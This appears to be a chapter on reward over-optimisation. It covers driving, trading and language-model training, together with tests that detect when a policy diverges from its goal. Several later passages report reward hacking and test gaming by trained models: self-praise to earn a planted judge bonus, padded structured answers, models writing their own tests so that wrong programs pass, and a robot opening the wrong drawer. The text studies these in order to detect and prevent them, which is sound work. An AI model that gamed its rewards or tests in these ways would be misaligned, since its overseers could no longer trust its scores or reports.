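Until its first error, the policy is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance that it makes an error at some point in a trip of T decisions is at most Tε. An error can at worst spoil all T decisions, so the policy makes at most T²ε bad decisions per trip on average. If a car makes ten decisions a second and departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions, the limit for a one-minute trip is 36 decisions, or 3.6 seconds of the worst possible driving. For a ten-minute trip, it is six minutes.

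A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed how to replace T² with T. They measured ε in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and defined u as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost is then at most

uTε

If the expert could always undo a mistake within two seconds, u would be 20, and the limits would be 0.12 seconds for the one-minute trip and 1.2 seconds for the ten-minute one. To make ε small in these situations, Ross and his colleagues let the policy drive, asked the expert what to do in each situation the policy reached, and retrained the policy on the answers. They called the method DAgger, and Yang and colleagues trace some current training methods back to it. Another remedy is to disturb the recorded paths so that the network also trains on recoveries. A system called ChauffeurNet did this, according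 to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

The T² limit is a worst case, in which the car never recovers from its first error. The lower limit is useful only if an expert can label unfamiliar situations, the network can learn from the labels, and mistakes are reversible. A single action that causes a crash may ruin the rest of the trip, so u can be nearly as large as T, which makes the limit grow with T² again. A developer can estimate the first ε from recordings of human driving, but estimating the second requires letting the policy drive.

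### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

The simplest open-loop score is the average distance between the path a policy proposes and the path the human driver took. A harmless half-metre error to the left gets the same score as a half-metre error to the right that would hit a cyclist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a simple network matched the best systems on one such test using only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

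Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for systems that developers had tested both on recorded driving and in Bench2Drive, where the policy drives and the simulated traffic responds. They compared the systems' rankings on the two tests using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. For seven systems, they report a correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human path and the Bench2Drive score. If distance were a good predictor, the correlation would be close to −1, because a smaller distance should mean a higher score. The values in their table give −0.14, which is weaker still.

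The PDM score from NAVSIM did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. This score multiplies the terms for collisions (NC) and drivable area (DAC) by a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision and comfort. NAVSIM simulates each proposed path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

Bench2Drive's driving score also multiplies penalties. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The final score is the average over 220 routes.

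| System | PDM score | NC | Progress | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

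Only three of the 28 pairs of systems change order between the two tests. Two of those involve SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. It had the best results of the eight for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Wang and colleagues argue that it drives too cautiously and loses points in closed loop for being slow and running out of time.

That explanation is doubtful, because the version of the driving score they used for these eight systems leaves out the penalty for slowness and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two systems that overtook it. They also suggest that a car that keeps well clear of recorded traffic may get stuck when it has to negotiate a gap with drivers who react, and this explanation fits better. Chance may also have contributed, since the same system's driving score can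 vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive is only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

Eight systems are enough to show that the PDM score is related to closed-loop driving, but too few to show how closely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The correlation for distance, −0.36 across seven systems, has an interval from about −0.88 to 0.54, so the study does not prove that distance is useless. The two correlations also come from different versions of the driving score and different sets of systems, with only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt in both sets. The PDM score ranks those three correctly and distance ranks them in reverse order, but with three systems either result could easily be due to chance.

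The sample is even weaker evidence about which parts of the PDM score matter. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while avoiding collisions had only 0.45. But every system scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so there was little variation to correlate. Several simpler formulas, including DAC × EP, matched the full score's correlation of 0.90.

The systems differ in their cameras, networks and training data, so a correlation across them doesn't show that raising one system's PDM score will improve its driving. A Waymo study cited by Wang and colleagues offers some evidence that it might. Within a single family of models, open-loop errors and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship. But the relationship may weaken once developers train on the score itself, as the correlation between speed and commute time did when cars learned to block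 the on-ramps.

### Training on the consequences

A developer can also train a policy in the situations that its own driving produces. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy trained by imitation and lets it drive in a simulator. In each situation the policy reaches, a quick approximate simulation scores several possible paths for progress, safety and legality, and training makes the better ones more likely. This supplies plenty of feedback, but the approximation gets other drivers' reactions wrong. CRAFT therefore adds a correction based on the collisions and traffic violations that occur during the drive. A penalty keeps the policy close to a slowly updated copy of itself.

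CRAFT raised the driving score of a SparseDriveV2 variant from 66.4 to 71.1, and the policy succeeded on 111 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, up from 100. Without the correction, the score reached only 68.4. CRAFT also raised the scores of two other policies, by 2.3 and 4.9 points. These gains are no larger than the variation between runs that Wang and colleagues describe, but luck is a less likely explanation because all three policies improved.

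However, two of the three policies became less successful at merging, which depends heavily on how other drivers respond. When CRAFT trained the SparseDriveV2 variant on a different set of scenarios, the variant's Bench2Drive score rose by only 0.6 points, so much of the benefit may be specific to the training scenarios. Chen and colleagues modified the Bench2Drive rules, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

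### How orders move prices

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people have offered to buy and sell. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 200 shares are for sale at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. A fund that buys 900 shares at once takes all of these offers and pays $586.30 on average, $0.36 more than the best price. The lowest remaining offer is $586.95. Other traders may notice the purchase and change their own orders. Market impact is the price change that an order causes, both directly and through these reactions.

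Funds usually split a large order into many small ones and spread them over hours or days. The average impact of the whole order approximately follows a square-root rule:

price move ≈ c × σ × √(Q/V)

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q is the order size, V is the total volume traded in a day, and c is a constant of roughly 1. If daily volatility is 2%, an order of 0.1% of daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.001, or about 6 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%). An order of 1% of daily volume is ten times as large but moves the price only about three times as far, by 20 basis points.

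Suppose a trading policy has an edge of 15 basis points, meaning that it expects to gain this much per dollar traded before impact. If investors trade $100 million of the stock each day and the fund pays the final price for the whole order, the results are:

| Share of daily volume | Size of order | Price move (basis points) | Profit on replayed prices | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
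| 0.1% | $100,000 | 6.3 | $150 | $87 |
| 0.25% | $250,000 | 10 | $375 | $125 |
| 0.56% | $562,500 | 15 | $844 | $0 |
| 1% | $1,000,000 | 20 | $1,500 | −$500 |

In a backtest on replayed prices, which don't react to trades, profit rises with every increase in trade size. Actual profit peaks when trade size reaches 0.25% of daily volume and then falls, like the gold reward of an over-optimised language model. This happens even if the strategy's edge is real and the backtest is free of selection bias and data leaks.

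The table overstates the cost of buying, because the fund buys its first shares before the price has moved far, but it omits the cost of selling later. If the price follows the square-root curve as the order fills, the average cost per share is two thirds of the final price move. If the price then recovers and the fund sells in the same way, buying and selling together cost about 8 basis points for the smallest order and 27 for the largest. The edge of 15 basis points still exceeds the cost only at the smaller size.

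Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the rule on eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They estimated the exponent, which the rule predicts is 0.5, from 2,299 single-stock data sets and found an average of 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated data with an exponent of exactly 0.5, they got the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation between stocks is probably measurement error.

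The constant c is less certain. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.84, which would reduce the moves of 6 and 20 basis points to about 5 and 17. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. With c at 0.34, the larger order would move the price by only 7 basis points and remain profitable. Vasaikar had to guess from anonymous data which trades belonged to the same order, so these estimates are less direct than the Japanese one.

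The rule also has a limited range. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), it holds for orders that traders execute neither very fast nor very slowly and that make up a small share of volume. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that it works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of volume, but breaks down for smaller ones because investors often trade in the same direction at the same time. If ten funds follow the same signal and each buys 0.1% of daily volume, the rule gives a price move of 20 basis points for their combined order, compared with 6 for one fund's order alone. A backtest of one fund's strategy would leave out this extra impact even if it correctly modelled the fund's own.

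An order can move the price even if the trader has no special knowledge. In *The "double" square-root law* (2025), researchers shuffled the traders' identities in Tokyo data and used the result to build artificial large orders. These had the same impact as real ones, which suggests that the effect is largely mechanical.

### Replayed prices and simulated traders

A backtest can deduct an estimate of an order's impact from the profits it reports, but the recorded market does not react to the order. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, point out that a recorded order book is enough to calculate the direct effect of using up other traders' offers, but not the indirect effect of those traders changing their behaviour.

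An alternative to replaying recorded orders is to simulate the traders. Balch and colleagues compared the two approaches in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator. In the replay, they placed buy orders for twice the number of shares available at the best price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the later orders still came from the recording.

The interactive version had 100 simple simulated traders, each with an imprecise estimate of what the share was worth. Every simulation was run twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without it, so any difference between the two runs came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level. The traders now held different numbers of shares, which changed what they were willing to pay, and some accepted the new market price to trade immediately.

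Nobody can run this experiment in a real market, because it would require observing the same day with and without the order. Balch and colleagues therefore could not tell which method was more realistic, although the lasting effect agreed better with existing models of impact. *Get Real* (2019) proposes measures of how closely simulated order books resemble real ones. A simulator could score well on these measures on ordinary days and still be wrong about how traders respond to an unusually large order.

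There is little evidence that policies trained among simulated traders work in real markets. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained and tested its policy in the ABIDES simulator. Cheridito and Weiss's policy beat standard ways of executing a large order, but again only in simulated markets. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fernández Vicente trained policies that continually offer to buy and sell, some against as many as seven competitors, and described the transfer from ABIDES to real markets as a significant challenge. Zhu and Cai's review of AI trading up to August 2026 found few audited records of trading with real money.

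A policy for hedging options has had a more realistic test, though it trained on simulated prices rather than among simulated traders. A bank that has sold a call option on a share index loses money if the index rises or becomes more volatile. It can offset much of this risk by holding some of the index and some of a second option, and adjusting both amounts daily. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) trained a policy to do this on prices from the Heston model, a standard model in which volatility itself varies at random. The policy was then tested on S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022 without further training.

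The policy reduced the standard deviation of profits and losses by 59% compared with hedging with the index alone, while the method that traders normally use with the same two instruments reduced it by 52%. On simulated prices the reductions were 63% and 55%, so the policy kept nearly all of its advantage over the usual method on real prices. The 1,193 test cases are weaker evidence than their number implies, because they come from only 15 separate periods of 60 trading days. The test shows that the policy could handle real price movements. However, it used recorded quotes, which did not change in response to the policy's trades, so it does not show whether the policy could handle a market's reaction to its own orders.

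### Randomising the simulator

Colombi and colleagues fitted the Heston model separately to each of 251 trading days in 2018 and trained the policy on all 251 versions. This technique, domain randomisation, is common practice in reinforcement learning, according to *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026). The policy's input usually does not identify the current version, so training favours behaviour that earns a high average reward across all versions.

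Suppose the fund with the 15-point edge doesn't know whether c is 0.34 or 1. If its simulator always uses 0.34, the policy learns to trade about 2.2% of daily volume, which earns about $1,080 if c is 0.34 but loses about $3,100 if c is 1. If the simulator uses each value half the time, the policy learns to trade about 0.56%, which earns about $550 if c is 0.34 and roughly breaks even if c is 1.

A policy that could first place a small order and watch the price might work out which value applied, then choose the best order size for that value. A policy cannot learn the value this way when its actions do not affect what it observes, as in many models of hedging.

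Researchers still need to check whether randomisation helps with a given task. Colombi and colleagues' results do not show whether it helps with hedging, because they do not compare training on many versions with training on one. *SAiFE-gym* (2026) makes such a comparison for policies that supply funds to a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. One policy trained with fixed volatility and a fixed rate of incoming orders, and another trained with random values of both. The researchers tested both policies at 20 combinations of these settings, 11 of them outside the training range. All the tests used the same simulator, so they measure how well a policy copes with new settings, but not how well it copes with traders who behave differently from the simulated ones.

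Randomisation prepares a policy only for differences that the developers include. In all 251 versions of Colombi and colleagues' simulator, trading costs money but never moves the price, so adding versions with other levels of volatility would not teach the policy to keep its orders small.

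## Tests before deployment

Over-optimisation raises the proxy reward by definition, so a high training score cannot rule it out. Scoring the policy with the same proxy on fresh samples from the training environment can reveal overfitting but not over-optimisation. In the earlier example of the chatbot that invents sources, a weak penalty produced a policy with 84% faulty answers and an average score of 4.34. That policy would score about the same on new prompts.

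A test can reveal a divergence between the proxy and the goal only if good and bad policies would get different results. Developers can have a second judge evaluate the policy, test it in situations where the proxy and the goal conflict, or compare it with a policy they already trust.

### Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks

Before training a policy, developers can test the reward model with little compute on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of answers with known labels. The model's accuracy is how often it prefers the right answer. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policies.

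Later evidence suggests that how well a benchmark score predicts results depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-16 sampling. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Low scores were somewhat predictive of poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, mainly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy did. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

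The amount of optimisation may explain part of this difference. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, so the policy might well have written the chosen answers anyway. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, so accuracy on a benchmark's answers may be misleading, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models predict individual users' preferences. The benchmarks' rank correlations with policy results ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. The exact values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero.

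In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average result on eight other tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B both write an explanation before choosing an answer. Lai and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound explanations, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The better answer is sympathetic and also contains a bulleted list, and a reward model chose it for the list. A policy trained on such choices could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

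Lai and colleagues counted a reward model's choice as correct only if its explanation also matched a reference. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with policy results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of the difference comes from one of the seven policies, which collapsed. Among the other six, the correlations on the same benchmark were 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Checking explanations helped mainly by exposing the one bad reward model, which is still what a developer would want from the test.

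An accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly if it gives every answer nearly the same score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an accurate 8-billion-parameter judge gave almost constant rewards to different answers to the same prompt. The training method relies on comparing such answers, so these rewards provided little information for improving the policy. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose scores varied more produced a better policy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing reward models in the way developers will use them.

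### Scoring checkpoints with an independent judge

Gao and colleagues could see true quality fall because they scored the policy with a gold model throughout optimisation. In ordinary training, developers can save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and score each checkpoint's outputs with a judge that plays no part in training.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter policy that was learning to answer medical questions. Its reward came from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged which criteria each answer met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%.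 It then fell while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

The size of the gap is not evidence of over-optimisation, because one judge may be stricter. If the training judge always gives 30 points too many, its curve is 30 points higher but has the same shape, so a fixed bias cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

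The stronger judge may be biased against certain types of answer. If it is biased against long answers, for example, the policy's score may fall as its answers grow longer, even if they are no worse. Yang and colleagues therefore examined the answers themselves. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

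Part of a fall from the peak can also be luck. If true quality is constant and each checkpoint's average has a standard error of one point, the highest of 30 checkpoints will be about two points too high on average, and the later ones will seem to have declined. Scoring the apparent peak and the final checkpoint again on new prompts removes this effect. The 22-point fall in science is far too large to be luck. In the medical run, the average over the last 200 steps was only three points below the peak, which is weaker evidence of a real decline, although smaller policies had similar falls.

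A test that stops too early can miss the divergence. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge so that they could tell when exploitation began. Answers with a particular feature, such as self-praise, received a bonus of 0.5 on top of their ordinary score. In six of eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. A test that ended at step 100 would have missed four of the six.

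The choice of test questions also matters. One policy that was supposed to learn to follow instructions learned to praise itself instead. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, while a policy that Wang and colleagues trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark of chatbot answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have preferred the worse policy.

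No judge can reveal a fault that it shares with the training judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated graders, describes policies that learned to exploit a training judge and also fooled the gold judge. Their outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. To depend less on any one model, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different companies and takes their unanimous verdict on each criterion. But its training judge and its panel use the same rubric, so comparing their verdicts cannot expose a fault in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a strong training judge did not become less accurate during training, yet judges who ignored the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

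Cost also limits testing. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so they used it only at checkpoints. For driving, an independent judge could be a human rater or a measure that the reward leaves out, such as commute time. For trading, the fund needs prices that were not used in the search.

### Situations in which the proxy and the goal conflict

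Developers can also test a policy in situations where earning the proxy reward and achieving the goal require different actions. Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two goals in this way. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) similarly uses multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that names an answer. On those questions, choosing the hinted answer earns the proxy reward, and choosing the correct answer earns the true reward. When these answers differ, the policy's choice shows which reward it is earning.

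A test of a driving policy can use the earlier example of 20 cars, two of them on a ramp. The developer simulates two versions of the scene, both with a gap in the highway traffic large enough for a safe merge. In the open version, the road behind the gap is clear, so merging slows nobody down. In the crowded version, cars behind the gap have to slow down if the two ramp cars merge.

| Version | Action | Mean velocity (m/s) | Average commute over 1 km (seconds) |
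|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Merge | 28.0 | 36 |
| Open | Stop for ten minutes | 25.2 | 92 |
| Crowded | Merge | 24.0 | 42 |
| Crowded | Stop for ten minutes | 25.2 | 92 |

In the open version, merging is better by both measures. In the crowded version, stopping gives the higher mean velocity but more than doubles the average commute. A policy that stops in both versions may be unable to merge. One that merges in the open version but stops in the crowded one can merge, and probably learned to stop because of the proxy.

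Excessive caution about the following cars could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, the developer can train a second policy on commute time, with everything else unchanged. If that policy merges in both versions, the reward caused the difference. Twenty runs of each version would be enough to identify a policy that nearly always stops in crowded traffic, but they would have an 82% chance of missing a policy that stops once in a hundred merges.

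In trading, profit on replayed prices increases with order size, while profit after market impact eventually falls. A developer can test whether a policy accounts for this impact by running it twice in a simulated market that reacts to orders. The signals and volatility stay the same, but the second run has a tenth of the daily volume. Under the square-root rule, the best order is a fixed share of daily volume. For the fund with an edge of 15 basis points, the best order was $250,000 when investors traded $100 million a day, so it should be $25,000 when they trade $10 million. Training only to maximise profit on replayed prices would not lead a policy to reduce its orders in this way. If it still buys $250,000 of shares, it moves the price by 32 basis points and loses about $415, while the smaller order would earn $12.50.

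The developer doesn't need to know the constant in the square-root rule, because the best order shrinks tenfold whatever the constant is. But the policy can adjust only if it receives the daily volume as an input. The test doesn't show whether the original order was the right size. For example, a policy with a built-in limit of 5% of daily volume might reduce its orders as expected and still lose money in both markets.

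Similar tests can reveal a wrong goal that a policy learned from a correct reward. A simulated red light on an empty street shows whether a car stops for the light or only for the car in front. To test a trading policy, the developer can reverse the market's daily movements in the data while keeping each stock's performance relative to the market. Suppose the market rose 10% and two portfolios each gained 12%. One moved 1.2 times as much as the market and had no other source of profit, so it would lose about 12% in the reversed market. The other moved 0.2 times as much as the market and gained 10 percentage points from its choice of stocks, so it would still gain about 8%.

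Such tests give clear results, but someone has to think of the fault first. A developer who never suspected that stopping could raise the mean velocity would have no reason to build the crowded version.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

Comparing a policy with a trusted one can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to test detectors that make this comparison. It contains 74 policies that they trained on five of their faulty rewards, using networks of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous cases. A detector must identify the problematic policies without seeing the true reward, by comparing them with a trusted policy, which is a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding results.

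The detectors let the unknown policy act and, in the situations it reaches, measure how much its probabilities of taking each action differ from the trusted policy's. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the distances are

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Hellinger distance = ½ × sum of (√P − √Q)² over all actions

Suppose the trusted policy would speed up 90% of the time and slow down 10% of the time, and the unknown policy would do the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two policies is then 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.40, out of a maximum of 1. Pan and colleagues calculated these distances at regular intervals and used either their mean or their range.

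The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and fault in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, velocity measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
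| Highway merge, velocity instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic restrictions, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so a developer with a new task would not know which detector to use. The scores are also imprecise. The highest, 88.9%, means that the detector correctly ordered 24 of 27 pairs, each made up of one of nine problematic policies and one of three acceptable ones.

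As Laidlaw and colleagues note, the weak results for velocity are surprising because human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely. Averaging over a whole drive may hide a few decisive moments, which would explain why the range did better than the mean on this task.

Distance from a trusted policy also cannot distinguish harm from improvement, since a much better policy must also behave differently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined this problem in small grid worlds with three policies: a safe one, one that exploited a faulty reward, and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty on distance from the safe policy could rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, because any penalty strong enough to reject the exploit also rejected the improvement.

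A large distance is therefore a reason for people to look at what the policy does, but does not prove that anything is wrong. A policy can also be unsafe when the distance is small. In Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually did great harm.

### Predicting exploitation before training

Some faults are already visible in the initial policy's behaviour. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned reward model, Robometer, scored its attempts from camera images. Developers commonly check that such a reward model separates successes from failures, and that training on it raises the success rate.

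Robometer passed both checks. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, and training raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When Luo and colleagues instead trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance. In trials on a real robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on task completion.

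The scores of the initial policy's attempts explain the result. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The formula for how optimisation reweights answers implies that, under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both met this condition. Robometer still looked accurate overall because most failures made little progress and were easy to score low.

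The developer can apply the same rule before training by running the initial policy, sorting its attempts by outcome and comparing the average score for each outcome. Luo and colleagues tried this check on a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with another cube as a decoy. The check flagged one of three set-ups, and in that one, training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rate fell from 18% to zero.

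The check was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. It required 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. However, someone has to decide which wrong outcomes to look for, and the initial policy must produce enough of them to measure. The check would not detect an exploit that the policy discovers only during training.

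In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict when a known exploit will become common. In their main experiments, language models learned to write programs in an environment with a loophole. A model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by writing its own tests, which a wrong program could pass. Deng and colleagues define the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the model's programs exploit the loophole.

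SimHack simulates the training run without training the language model. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, exploit the loophole or do neither. At each step it draws imaginary programs from these probabilities, works out which ones training would reward, and updates the probabilities. It estimates the size of the updates from earlier runs, including how much an exploit on one problem encourages exploits on others.

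SimHack learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for eight new training plans with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset had an error of 11.3% and a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual onsets. Running each plan five times and using the results to predict further runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies considerably between runs of the same plan.

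How often the model exploited the loophole before training did not reliably predict the onset of exploitation during training. The order of the problems and the number of programs the model wrote for each one also mattered. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four problem orders. In real training with these orders, exploitation became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

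SimHack needs earlier runs on the same collection of problems and a reliable way to detect the exploit, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has found. Stopping training at the predicted onset is also not safe, because a model could be exploiting the loophole in 40% of its programs well before that step.

### Choosing tests for each cause

A developer who suspects a particular cause of failure can choose a test for it, but that test may miss other causes. For example, neither closed-loop evaluation nor a deflated Sharpe ratio would expose a goal missing from the reward. For changes in the world after training, developers can test only the possibilities they think of.

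| Cause of the divergence | Test for driving | Test for trading |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in choosing the highest-scoring policy | Score the chosen policy again on new simulated trips | Deflate the Sharpe ratio, counting every strategy tried |
| Errors in the score that optimisation exploits | Have independent raters score checkpoints throughout training | Recalculate the profits with separately built software and price data |
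| Part of the goal missing from the reward | Compare merging in open and crowded traffic, and measure commute time | Measure large losses and other risks that the reward omits |
| Wrong goal learned from a correct reward | Simulate a red light with no car in front | Reverse the market's movements but keep the differences between stocks |
| Inaccurate simulator or backtest | Repeat the same manoeuvres in simulation and on a test track | Compare simulated trades with small real ones |
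| Other people's reactions to the policy | Run the policy in closed loop with drivers who respond | Reduce the daily volume in a market that reacts, and check that orders shrink |
| A fault nobody has thought of | Compare actions with those of a trusted driving policy, and review large differences | Compare trades with those of a simple trusted strategy, and review large differences |
| Changes in the world after training | Simulate new road layouts, traffic rules and weather | Test on past crises and simulated changes in fees and volatility |

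## Evidence after deployment

Developers can simulate past crises and new road layouts, but real use will include situations that nobody thought to simulate. A faulty policy can also do harm once it is deployed, so developers usually release policies in stages, with more at stake in each stage.

### Running without control

In shadow mode, a driving policy runs in a car that a human drives. It receives the live sensor data and proposes actions, but only the human controls the steering and brakes. The developer then examines the moments when the policy's proposed actions differed from the human's.

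Shadow mode tests the policy on current roads with real sensors, and it can reveal inputs that the simulator never produced. But it is still open-loop evaluation, because the human's driving determines what the policy sees next. If the policy would stop on a crowded ramp, the log records the proposed stop, but the human merges, and a few seconds later the policy receives the view from the highway. The test therefore doesn't show the delay that the stop would have caused other drivers. The human's steering also prevents small errors from building up.

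The equivalent for a fund is paper trading, in which the policy receives live prices and places imaginary orders. Because the prices are live, neither leaked data nor a language model's memory can explain a good result.

However, imaginary orders do not move prices, and the fund has to guess which of them other traders would have accepted. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and the policy offers to buy at $99.95. A simple paper record counts a purchase whenever the price touches $99.95. In a real market, earlier offers at the same price are filled first, so the fund is most likely to get its shares when the price keeps falling. If the price touches $99.95 and recovers at once, the fund often gets no shares, but the paper record still counts a purchase.

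### Small exposures

At the next stage the policy acts, but on a small scale. For example, a car may drive itself with a person ready to take over. This is closed-loop evaluation, but when the person takes over, the developer can't observe whether the car would have crashed and has to estimate it, often with the same simulator that the road test was meant to check.

A fund can trade small sums of real money to learn its true fees, its delays and how many of its orders go unfilled. But an order for $10,000 barely moves the price, so the fund learns little about the cost of an order for $1 million. A chatbot developer can run an A/B test, giving a new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

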